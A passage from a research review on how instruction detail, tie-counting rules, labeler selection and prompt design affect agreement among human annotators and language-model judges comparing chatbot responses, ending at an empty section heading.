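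| Jin and colleagues (TaP) | Three options, no criteria mentioned | 78% on average | 0.57–0.68 |
| Zheng and colleagues (MT-Bench) | One paragraph naming six factors | 63–67% | 0.45–0.51 |
| Lyu and colleagues (HREF) | Five questions, two worked examples | 67.0%, against three others | 0.36 or lower |
| Stureborg and colleagues | Five criteria, nine-example tutorial | 57.3%, then 73.2% | 0.26, then 0.53 |
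| Zhou and colleagues (RMB), helpfulness | Up to ten key features for each prompt | 70% | 0.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues (RMB), harmlessness | Up to ten key features for each prompt | 86% | 0.72 |

In the table, agreement does not rise as instructions become more detailed. On general quality, a campaign that mentions no criteria has the highest kappa, and the campaign with features for each prompt has about the same agreement as the one that asked only which response was more helpful. Guidance may still help, because the campaigns differ in many other ways, and some of those differences are large enough to hide a real effect.

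### Which responses the labelers compared

In Stiennon's project, two researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs and 80 percent of the easiest. Suppose one campaign draws 80 percent of its comparisons from the hard kind, and another draws 80 percent from the easy kind:

- mostly hard: 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 80% = 68%
- mostly easy: 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 80% = 77%

The same people following the same instructions would appear 9 percentage points more consistent, which is about half the gap between the lowest and highest agreement rates that campaigns usually report.

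MT-Bench shows a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 and a human labeler chose the same response, excluding ties, for each pair of models. Agreement was about 70 percent when the two models won about equally often, and nearly 100 percent when one almost always won. Two human labelers should show the same pattern, because they have little to disagree about when one model is clearly better.

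The design of the later campaigns may therefore explain part of the pattern in the table. For TaP, Jin and colleagues collected responses from 65 models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest. They kept five varied responses per prompt, always including one from GPT-4 when GPT-4 had written the prompt. Many of the resulting pairs were probably easy to judge.

The RMB team dropped prompts that a weak model could already answer well, and pairs that GPT-4 scored at least 2.5 points apart on a five-point scale. Its labelers, who had the most specific guidance, therefore never saw the most lopsided pairs. MT-Bench, by contrast, let labelers skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, which probably removed some close calls and raised agreement.

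### How researchers count ties

Some campaigns force a choice, while others let labelers mark a tie but count ties in different ways. Suppose two labelers judge 100 comparisons. They pick the same response in 50, pick different responses in 15 and both mark a tie in 10. In the other 25, one marks a tie and the other picks a response.

| Rule | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only identical choices count | 60% |
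| Half credit if just one labeler marks a tie | 72.5% |
| Leave out every comparison with a tie | 77% |
| A tie agrees with any choice | 85% |

The labels are the same in every row, yet the first three rules alone produce agreement rates that span almost the whole published range. Researchers have used all four rules. The Tülu team gave half credit when only one of two annotators chose a tie, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two people choosing evenly at random among A, B and tie would score 56 percent under that rule, compared with 33 percent if only identical choices counted.

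For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues published human agreement with and without ties:

| | Ties as a third option | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 63% | 81% |
| Second turn | 67% | 82% |
| Agreement by chance | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out ties removed about a third of the votes and raised agreement by 15 to 18 percentage points. The higher chance level accounts for some of this increase, but kappa also rises, from 0.45 to 0.62 on first turns. Leaving out ties probably also removed many of the hard comparisons. The abstract gives only the higher rate, as over 80 percent agreement between humans. Comparing that figure with TaP's 78 percent, which appears to include ties, would rank the two campaigns in the wrong order.

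The most lenient rule, which counts a tie as agreeing with any choice, can raise agreement even more. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used two language models to judge simulated interviews. One marked a tie in 32 percent of comparisons and the other in 17 percent. Depending on which kinds of interview they compared, the two judges agreed 30.5 to 76.5 percent of the time when only identical choices counted, and 86.5 to 99 percent under the lenient rule.

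It can be hard to tell which rule produced an agreement figure. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a later analysis of MT-Bench, reports 82.7 percent human agreement but a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of only 0.478, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 82.7 percent agreement would give an alpha of about 0.65 if two options were chosen equally often. An alpha of 0.478 is close to what Zheng's rates give with ties included, so the two figures probably reflect different ways of handling ties or comparisons between different people.

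### Whose choices researchers compare

In HREF, Lyu and colleagues had four people judge each pair of responses. The reported 67.0 percent is how often one person's choice matched the most common choice of the other three. This rate is usually higher than agreement between two labelers, because a majority of three is steadier than one person. If every comparison were equally contested, 67 percent by this measure would correspond to about 62 percent between two labelers. If some comparisons were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, both rates would be 67 percent. Actual agreement between two labelers is probably between 62 and 67 percent.

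Zheng and colleagues also compared each labeler with the majority. With ties included, this raised agreement from 63 to 81 percent on first turns and from 67 to 83 percent on second turns. Without ties, agreement rose from 81 to 90 percent on first turns and from 82 to 91 percent on second turns.

This increase probably comes from how agreement is calculated rather than from the labelers. If a person's own vote counts toward the majority, part of the agreement is automatic. When two people disagree, their agreement with each other is zero, but each gets half credit for matching an evenly split "majority". With two or three voters and two options, agreement with the majority is always exactly halfway between pairwise agreement and 100 percent. All four of Zheng's figures are within one percentage point of that halfway mark.

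Published work has also compared agreement rates from different pairings of annotators as if they were one measure. Stureborg and colleagues compare their rate of 73.2 percent with 63.0 percent for Anthropic's campaign, 73.0 percent for Stiennon's and 77.3 percent for InstructGPT, in a table of agreement between crowdworkers. But Anthropic's figure is for agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, and InstructGPT's is for an unscreened group that did not produce its training data. Stureborg and colleagues note that their own labelers had three options instead of two, which makes agreement harder.

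### Screening, feedback and subject matter

In the vaccine campaign, agreement rose from 57.3 percent in the first round to 73.2 percent in the second, although the criteria apparently stayed the same. First-round workers already needed a strong record on the platform and had to pass a short entrance exam. For the second round, the researchers invited back the 8 percent of workers who had scored best on the tutorial, raised pay from about $15–20 to $25–30 an hour, offered $100 bonuses to the best quarter of workers and gave them feedback during the work.

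The 16-point rise is larger than most differences between campaigns, but its cause is unclear. Larger models wrote many of the responses in the second round, so the comparisons changed as well. Selecting annotators by their tutorial scores probably also contributed, since a good score meant making the same choices as the researchers, and people who share the researchers' view will tend to agree with each other.

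Some screening tests do little to select for shared taste. Lyu and colleagues tested 50 applicants on ten pairs with an obvious winner and kept 16 who got at least nine right. This removes careless or confused labelers, but not those whose tastes differ on closer pairs. Screened groups also don't always agree more. In InstructGPT, the unscreened labelers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones.

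Subject matter can affect agreement as much as selection does. In RMB, labelers received the same kind of guidance for harmlessness and helpfulness but agreed 16 points more often on harmlessness. Labelers can often easily see that one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, although the benchmark also included pairs in which both responses were harmless.

HREF's labelers used one guideline for 11 kinds of task, and their agreement ranged from 59.5 percent on open questions to 74.3 percent on reasoning about numerical data. Each task had about 160 pairs on average, so part of the range is noise. But the ranking of tasks makes sense, since agreement was also high on extracting facts from a text, at 73.8 percent, and low on brainstorming, at 62.6 percent. Lyu and colleagues suggest that responses to open-ended requests differ in content, detail and tone at once, and that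 people weigh these differently. A campaign with many data questions would therefore report higher agreement than one with many requests for ideas, even if both used HREF's guideline.

### What a campaign would need to report

An agreement rate is comparable with another campaign's only if readers can see how each was produced. Researchers would need to publish at least:

- the full instructions, including examples, tutorials and any changes made along the way
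- how they selected labelers, how many they rejected, and what feedback labelers received
- which models wrote the responses, how the researchers paired them, and which pairs they left out
- agreement for easy and hard pairs separately, and for each kind of task
- how often two labelers chose the same response, chose opposite responses, both marked a tie, or split between a tie and a response
- whose choices they compared, and whether a person's own vote counted toward a majority
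- the number of shared comparisons and a confidence interval

Publishing every individual label, with an anonymous code for each labeler, would cover several of these points, because readers could apply any tie rule and any pairing they liked. The MT-Bench and HREF teams have both released their human judgments. But even complete reporting would not isolate the effect of the instructions if each campaign uses different labelers and responses. To isolate it, researchers have to give comparable labelers different instructions for the same comparisons.

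## Do more detailed instructions raise human agreement in controlled experiments?

More detailed instructions can raise agreement, but the size of the effect varies widely. In an experiment with tweets, a detailed guideline raised agreement from slightly above chance to a high level. In experiments with language-model responses, narrower questions and checklists raised it by only about 4 to 7 percentage points. Those experiments also changed the question that people answered, so they don't show what a longer guideline would do on its own.

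### Three sets of instructions for the same tweets

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest experiment, reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful, in the same order, and only their instructions differed.

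| Question | Further guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappa is less than half of InstructGPT's 0.45, although the raw agreement rate of 73.9 percent is similar to the rates from language-model annotation campaigns. The published figures imply that about 80 percent of the labels in each group fell into one category, so two people would often have agreed by chance.

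The group given only a one-sentence definition helps separate the effect of detailed guidelines from the effect of asking people to apply criteria instead of consulting their feelings. This group agreed no more than people who gave their personal view, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Asking people to apply criteria therefore had no visible effect until the researchers spelled the criteria out. People given the short definition had probably fallen back on their own opinions. The definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or a member of one for belonging to it, but it left open what counts as abusive.

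The comparison is flawed because the group with detailed guidelines, unlike the group with the short definition, was also asked to disregard their feelings about whether a post was hateful. This probably explains little of the gap, because people who set their feelings aside still need something to judge by. A fourth group, given that request and only the short definition, would have shown how much the request mattered. The experiment also tested just two amounts of guidance, so a single page might have worked as well as the full guidelines.

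Röttger and colleagues also chose tweets that were likely to divide people, keeping only those on which one of three earlier labelers had disagreed with the other two. They point out that people can agree very often on clear cases even with minimal guidelines. On a random sample of tweets, agreement would probably have started higher and risen less.

### When disagreement counts as an error

The experiment illustrates Röttger and colleagues' distinction between two ways of collecting labels. In the descriptive paradigm, researchers ask annotators for their own beliefs and treat the labels as a detailed survey. In the prescriptive paradigm, they choose one belief, write it into the guidelines and ask everyone to apply it. Someone studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

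Agreement means different things depending on what researchers ask people to do. If they ask how people personally feel, a kappa of 0.20 isn't a failure. At most, it shows how subjective the question is, although careless answers lower it too. If they ask people to apply guidelines, each disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines didn't cover the case, so the researchers can retrain the labelers or add a rule.

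Comparisons of language-model responses can be descriptive or prescriptive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries compared responses according to their own opinion, not an external rubric. This is descriptive labeling, and a longer guideline would defeat its purpose. InstructGPT's instructions are mostly prescriptive, since they rank qualities and include a rule for exceptions.

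Anthropic's 2022 campaign is harder to classify. Its crowdworkers relied on their own intuitions, as in a survey, but Anthropic then used their answers to train a reward model that gave each response a single score, as if everyone had applied one standard. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the two approaches like this, because the labels then don't usably record a range of beliefs or consistently reflect one.

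Prescriptive labeling has its own drawbacks. Someone has to decide whose beliefs go into the guidelines, and people who weren't involved may find that theirs were left out. No guidelines cover every case, so labelers still use personal judgment for the rest. Long guidelines also take time to learn and consult. A leaked version of Facebook's rules for content moderators was 300 pages long.

### Two narrow questions instead of one broad one

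*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on comparisons of language-model responses. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's comparisons. The Peking University team had crowdworkers rank a small model's responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. As a test, the team then collected labels on responses from the same round of training but asked only for one overall preference, and it reports that everything else stayed the same.

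| Question | Agreement between crowdworkers | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Which response is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal consequences, and the other gives a full, well-organized answer. Most people can see that the refusal is safer and that the other response does more of what the user asked. They only have to decide which of these matters more if they are asked for an overall preference instead of answering a separate question about each.

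Developers still have to trade helpfulness against harm, however. Dai and colleagues moved this trade-off from the labelers to the training procedure, which makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping a separate harm score below a limit. InstructGPT's researchers instead wrote a priority order into the guidelines. Under either approach, developers make a decision that individual labelers would otherwise make differently.

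The gain probably depends on how often helpfulness and safety conflict. Suppose labelers agree on 75 percent of ordinary comparisons but only 50 percent of those in which the safer response is less helpful. If a third of all comparisons involve this conflict, overall agreement is about 67 percent, and removing the conflict could add about 8 points. If only a tenth do, overall agreement is 72.5 percent, and removing the conflict could add at most 2.5 points. Prompts in the first round came mainly from safety datasets, so conflicts were probably much more common than in everyday use.

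Dai and colleagues don't report a margin of error. With independent samples, a 7-point gap would need about 320 comparisons per question to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95 percent level, and a 5-point gap about 740. The project labeled many more comparisons than that, but they don't report how many of them two people judged.

The researchers also inspected at least a tenth of each batch. They approved at least 90 percent of the labels when the questions were separate, and fewer than 80 percent when there was only an overall question. This supports the main result, but approval is a looser measure than independent agreement. If crowdworkers had independently matched the researchers 90 percent of the time, any two crowdworkers judging similar comparisons would have agreed at least 80 percent of the time, but they agreed only 69 percent of the time. Perhaps the researchers saw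 each label before judging whether it was acceptable, in which case they could have approved either answer to a close call.

### Checklists for individual questions

A different way to add detail is to list what a good answer to each prompt must contain. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) did this for 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. They hired 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote the questions from cases they had worked on. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements.

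Two experts then judged responses from six language models to each question, without knowing which model had written which. They used three methods:

- ranking the six responses by preference
- scoring each response from 1 to 5 on a common rubric of five qualities, such as reasoning and communication
- marking each item on the question's checklist as a hit, a partial hit or a miss

The researchers also converted the scores and checklist marks into rankings and compared the two experts' rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, the same formula as kappa when two options are equally common, so tau can be read as approximate agreement on ordinary comparisons.

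| Source of the ranking | Tau between two experts | Approximate agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.34 | 67% |
| Common rubric | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Checklist for the question | 0.43 | 71.5% |

The common rubric made almost no difference. Its questions, such as whether the logic was sound, covered qualities that experts would probably consider anyway and left them to decide how well each response did. The case-specific checklist raised agreement by about 4.5 points, consistent with the tweet experiment, where specific criteria also helped more than general ones.

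Arnal and colleagues don't give margins of error for these figures. For two random rankings of six items, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so an average over 413 questions would have a standard error of about 0.02. The checklist's advantage of 0.08 to 0.09 is therefore probably real, although the same few dozen experts produced all the rankings.

Agreement between experts differed more between rubrics and checklists in their raw scores than in their rankings. The correlation between two experts' scores was 0.29 with rubrics and 0.52 with checklists. Experts may disagree on whether a plan deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5, but they can more easily agree on whether it includes a required step. Part of the gap may also arise because some checklists were harder to satisfy than others. Both experts would give low scores on those, which would raise the correlation even if they disagreed about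 which response was best.

In this non-randomized study, the same people used all three methods on the same responses, so filling in the checklist could have influenced their preference ranking and made the methods look more alike than they are. Each person's checklist ranking differed from their preference ranking on roughly one pair in six. Some of these differences are probably inconsistency, but some may reflect qualities that the experts cared about and the checklist left out.

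The method also takes too much expert time for most campaigns to use on tens of thousands of prompts. Judging six long responses to one question took an expert about five hours. Question writers revised their questions and checklists about 30 times on average before passing an automatic difficulty filter, which rejected any question for which a model met more than 60 percent of the checklist.

### Breaking up a judgment

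Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, tested a way to identify hate speech without asking annotators to make that difficult judgment directly. They gave 15 comments from Maltese news sites to two groups of 12 people. One group read the definition of hate speech in Malta's Criminal Code and labeled each comment yes or no. The other group answered a series of smaller questions: whether the comment was negative, whom it targeted, and whether it contained elements such as an insult, a threat or a suggestion. The researchers then derived a yes-or-no label from those answers, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or a threat.

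Raw agreement rose from 76.8 to 84.6 percent. The paper reports that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69 and that Randolph's kappa, which assumes all options are equally likely by chance, rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The paper probably swapped these two rows. With two options, Randolph's kappa is always twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.54 and 0.69. Fleiss' kappa therefore most likely rose from 0.48 to 0.58, about two-thirds of the gain given in the paper's text.

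With only 15 comments, a change on two or three of them could account for the whole effect. The method also hides some disagreement, because a comment gets the same final label whether a participant marks it as a threat or a suggestion. Participants agreed much less on how a comment expressed its attitude than on what the attitude was and whom it targeted. Assimakopoulos and colleagues plan to improve the instructions for judging how the attitude is expressed.

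### Examples of ambiguous cases

The researchers in the Maltese pilot decided in advance which distinctions mattered, whereas Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked workers to find them. Their experiment used images, not text, and one of its questions was "Is there a dog in this image?" The answer is unclear when the image shows a wolf, a cartoon dog or a robot dog.

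Pradhan and colleagues' method has three stages. First, workers search the web for images that the instructions leave unclear and give each a short tag, such as "toy dog". The researcher then decides how to label some of these images. Finally, other workers label the real images with those decisions added to the instructions. Pradhan and colleagues tested this on 40 images with three questions, each of which the researcher could have meant in two ways. Nine people worked under each version of the instructions.

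They measured accuracy, meaning how often workers chose the label the researchers intended, and did not report agreement. The averages below cover all six tasks.

| Added to the instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Random examples | 78% |
| Images of ambiguous cases | 86% |
| Tags naming the ambiguous cases | 89% |
| Both images and tags | 89% |

Examples helped most when they addressed the points that workers found unclear. The gain was also larger when the researchers' meaning was further from what people would assume. When the question was whether an image showed a "fake dog" and the researchers meant an animal that looks like a dog, accuracy rose from 48 percent without examples to 79 percent with tags. For "toy dog", meaning a children's toy, accuracy rose from 93 to 97 percent.

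Workers also generalized from the examples. In one task, the added examples ruled out a robot dog, and workers then correctly excluded stuffed toys too, which no example had mentioned. So a guideline may not need to list every case. But the researchers had built the test images around the same kinds of ambiguity that workers had found in the first stage, so the examples were unusually relevant, and chatbot prompts are much more varied.

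In one task, better instructions probably lowered agreement. The researchers wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, contrary to what most people would assume. Only 15 percent of the labels on such animals were correct with random examples, compared with 74 percent with tags. If the images were about equally difficult, two workers would have agreed about 75 percent of the time with random examples, because most made the same mistake, and only about 62 percent of the time with tags. These figures appear to rest on just 27 labels per version, but they show how a guideline can move people away from a shared error before they reach a new consensus.

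### Changes to the format

Researchers can also change agreement without adding guidance. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes a new labeling tool at Google meant to make comparisons easier. Six trained people judged sets of five summaries, most written by language models. They picked the best summary with the old tool, while the new one let them rank as many of the best summaries as they liked and highlight words to see where those words appeared in the article and the summaries.

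Average kappa for the top choice fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The labelers had used the old tool for six months and were new to the other one. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 judgments. Average agreement with colleagues fell for every labeler except the one who never used the highlighting, although all of them had said in written feedback that it was useful.

Gooding and colleagues can't tell which change caused the drop, because the tool, the task and apparently the documents all changed together. Their result still suggests caution when testing a new guideline on experienced labelers. A detailed document may lower agreement at first simply because it is unfamiliar, so a short trial could underestimate how well it works.

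In the vaccine campaign, Stureborg and colleagues tried two formats before settling on direct comparison. When workers scored each response separately and the researchers derived the preference from the scores, agreement was 44.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for direct comparison. Separate scores produced more than twice as many ties, which the researchers consider one reason for the lower agreement. Assuming the choices other than ties split evenly between the two responses, kappa was about 0.13 for separate scores, half the figure for direct comparison.

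The evidence from machine translation is mixed. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), people who judged the two best systems agreed more when they compared two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. They agreed most when they marked errors in both translations side by side, which combined a detailed scheme with a direct comparison. For other pairs of systems, the ranking of the three designs by agreement varied between languages.

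### How the effects compare

The table puts the experiments on one approximate scale. The figures for Dai and colleagues are based on the assumption that the options were equally common, and those for Arnal and colleagues are Kendall's tau.

| Experiment | What people judged | What changed | Kappa or tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Tweets | Short definition to detailed guidelines | 0.15 to 0.78 |
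| Assimakopoulos and colleagues | News comments | One yes-or-no question to several smaller ones | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Dai and colleagues | Language-model responses | Overall preference to helpfulness only | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues | Language-model responses | Overall preference to safety only | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Arnal and colleagues | Language-model responses | Overall preference to common rubric | 0.34 to 0.35 |
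| Arnal and colleagues | Language-model responses | Overall preference to checklist | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Stureborg and colleagues | Answers about vaccines | Separate scores to direct comparison | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Gooding and colleagues | Mostly model-written summaries | New tool and ranking task | 0.59 to 0.46 |

The guidelines raised agreement on tweets by 0.63, more than four times the largest gain on language-model responses. On those responses, more specific questions or criteria raised agreement by at most 0.15, about as much as a change of format can raise or lower it.

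The tweet result may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses. Tweets are short and the same kinds of case recur, so labelers can use one rule to decide many of them, while a rule for comparing responses may apply to only a few prompts. A guideline can also define what counts as hate speech, but when two responses are both accurate, polite and complete, the labeler still has to judge which is better by degree. Labelers also have to notice the things the guideline covers, and checking a legal or medical claim in a long response can take much longer than the few seconds needed to spot a slur in a tweet.

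Low agreement among researchers is another reason to expect a smaller effect. In OpenAI's two summarization campaigns, the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.46 to 0.48, while strangers who read the hate-speech guidelines reached 0.78. If written criteria could settle most comparisons, the researchers who wrote them should have agreed more often. But those criteria were fairly loose, and the researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. A guideline that recorded the conclusions of such discussions might do better than any tested so far.

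Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that randomly assigned people to short or long guidelines for the same pairs of language-model responses, though one may exist elsewhere. *RubricBench* (2026) comes close. It had two people judge 100 pairs under different rubrics, but it reports how often they were right rather than how often they agreed. Other studies, such as *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), have varied the rubric for language models that act as labelers.

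Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to running this experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 72 to 77 percent, researchers would need about 1,200 comparisons under each guideline, with two people judging each. That is 4,800 labels, or $2,400 at 50 cents a label, plus the time people need to learn the longer guideline. The experiment would also need enough labelers in each group that a few unusual people couldn't determine the result.

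## Do more detailed instructions make language models agree with human labelers?

More detailed instructions sometimes raise a language model's agreement with human labelers, typically by one to three percentage points, depending on the kind of detail. They can also make several models agree more with one another without making any of them agree more with the human labelers.

### Models as labelers

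Developers increasingly use language models as labelers, mainly because they are cheap. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human labeler and $0.06 with GPT-4 at the prices of the time. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 judgments from five newer models, about a fifth of a cent each.

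Their low cost makes models convenient for testing instructions. A researcher can give one model the same responses under ten prompts. Each request starts afresh, so fatigue and memory of earlier answers don't affect the results, as they can with human labelers like the business experts in EuroExec.

These results are weaker evidence of how detailed instructions affect people. A model reads a ten-page guideline in seconds, so the experiments don't measure the time and effort that long guidelines take for human labelers. A model also starts with different knowledge and may misunderstand different things. In most of these experiments, only the model gets the new instructions, and the human labels come from existing datasets. If a new guideline counts wolves as dogs, as one did in Pradhan's experiment, a model that follows it perfectly will agree less with people who labeled the images without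 it. These experiments therefore measure how well an instruction describes what people did, which may differ from how well it would guide them.

### A longer preamble

Lee and colleagues ran an early version of this test with PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023. They used 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons for each of three tasks: summaries from Stiennon's project, and helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue from Anthropic's campaign. The short prompt essentially asked which response was better. The detailed prompt resembled instructions for human labelers. For summaries, it defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a paragraph each. They also tried adding examples and asking the model to explain its reasoning before it chose.

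| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Short, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Without examples or reasoning, the detailed prompt raised agreement with people by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. If the two prompts led to different choices on a tenth of the comparisons, differences below about 1 point could easily be due to chance, so only the gain on summaries is probably real. Asking for reasoning with the short prompt raised agreement on summaries by as much. Examples helped only on harmlessness, and using eight examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8 percent.

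Lee and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt helped with summaries because judging them is more complex. It may also have helped because it described a standard that the human labelers had used. Its four qualities are the ones Stiennon's team had defined for scoring summaries. Anthropic's crowdworkers had mostly followed their own intuitions, so a longer definition of "helpful" had no written standard to match.

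Lee's team considers 78 percent agreement good in absolute terms, because people in Stiennon's project agreed 73 to 77 percent of the time. The comparison favors the model, because Lee's team kept only summaries on which the human labeler had been highly confident, and people presumably agree more often on those too.

### Context, examples and separate questions

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, varied the instructions more systematically. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, on two kinds of task:

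- **Essay scoring.** Trained raters had given school essays on three topics an overall score. Other raters had scored the same essays on four or five criteria each, such as organization and word choice.
- **Instruction following.** Three experts had given 250 model responses an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response met particular requirements.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which doesn't penalize a model for scoring everything a point too low. For the separate criteria, they compared three ways of asking. The table averages their results over the 13 essay criteria.

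| Instructions to the model | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one prompt | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| One prompt per criterion | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| One prompt per criterion, with context and three scored essays | 0.60 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o gained almost entirely from the context and the examples, which showed a weak, a middling and a strong essay on the same topic. Llama gained from separate prompts, and adding the examples did not improve it further. Each gain is equivalent to roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points of agreement on pairs of essays, ignoring ties. GPT-4o improved most on persuasive essays, where it had agreed least with the raters.

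Separate prompts mattered far more for instruction following. When the models received all the yes-or-no questions at once, they answered "yes" to most of them, and tau was 0.17 for both. With one question per prompt, tau rose to 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama. This was the largest improvement in the study, although it added no detail. Adding examples then made little difference, probably because they came from other instructions with different requirements. For overall scores, three examples raised tau from 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.58 for Llama, but neither increase was statistically significant.

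More examples did not always improve agreement. The original essay rubrics included 10 to 18 scored essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.44 to 0.39 on the persuasive essays, where the examples came with explanations of their scores. On a topic whose examples had no explanations, the same cut raised tau slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64. The explanations may therefore matter more than the number of examples.

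Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex criteria lower agreement. GPT-4o agreed least with the overall scores on the persuasive essays, for which raters must weigh elaboration, organization, fluency and awareness of the audience together. But for the other two topics, students responded to a text they had read, so the topics differed in more than the complexity of their rubrics.

The evidence is clearer on strict aggregation, the rule the researchers used to combine scores on separate criteria. They counted one essay as better only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, so an essay that won on four criteria and narrowly lost on the fifth didn't count as better. On the persuasive essays, GPT-4o's tau with the human overall scores was 0.44 when it gave an overall score, 0.28 when the researchers combined its separate scores, and 0.40 when they combined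 separate scores it gave with context and examples. The criteria also didn't match what the overall raters had judged. One covered the conventions of writing, but the overall raters were told to ignore spelling and grammar errors.

Agreement among the experts made a larger difference than any of these edits. On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau was 0.79 for responses that all three experts scored the same, 0.56 when only two gave the same score, and 0.22 when all three scores differed. Some of this drop is unavoidable however the prompt is worded, because the average score is a noisy target when the experts disagree.

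### Rubrics and checklists for individual prompts

Specific criteria raised agreement between the EuroExec experts more than general ones did. In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether specific criteria also help models judge answers to research questions. Their rubrics had about eight items per question, drawn from published survey articles and a model's knowledge. An item might be whether an answer discusses a particular study or a known limitation of a method.

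The researchers asked a model twice which of two answers was better, swapping their order the second time, and gave an answer 4 points for each win. They then gave each answer up to 4 more points per rubric item, depending on how fully it covered the item, so the rubric points could outweigh the model's direct choice.

PhD-level annotators agreed with each other 84 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with them about 71 percent of the time without a rubric and 74 percent with one, which narrowed the gap to human agreement from 12.7 to 9.6 points. Rubrics helped in seven of eight fields. Yifei and colleagues suggest that a model judging without a rubric lacks expert knowledge, which the rubric partly supplies.

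The 3-point gain may overstate the effect of that knowledge. The model received half credit when its choice changed with the order of the answers, and the rubric could break many of those ties. The annotators also rated how well each answer covered the rubric, which may have led them to prefer answers that covered it better.

Checklists written by a model have given less consistent results. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six ways. On 885 comparisons, six of the eight models agreed with people least often when they had no checklist, although the gains for small models were slight. Human annotators had agreed on more than 90 percent of items in this dataset, so most of the comparisons probably had a fairly clear answer. When the models scored single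 responses from 1 to 5, checklists did not consistently help.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a model's ten repeated judgments of the same item conflicted. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when models compared responses, and in none of the 48 when they scored them. No type of checklist was best for every model. GPT-4o did best on both tasks with checklists whose items anticipated the correct answer, such as by asking whether a response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 meters.

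Some sensible items still lowered agreement. In the checklists that made a small model agree less with people, about 40 percent of the items were harmful, meaning that agreement improved without them. The researchers inspected 204 of the most harmful items and found 87 percent reasonable. People may have given those requirements little weight in their overall judgment. Noise is another possible explanation, because asking whether a rewritten email keeps a professional tone throughout improved agreement in one checklist and lowered it in another for the same task.

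### Effects on the trained model

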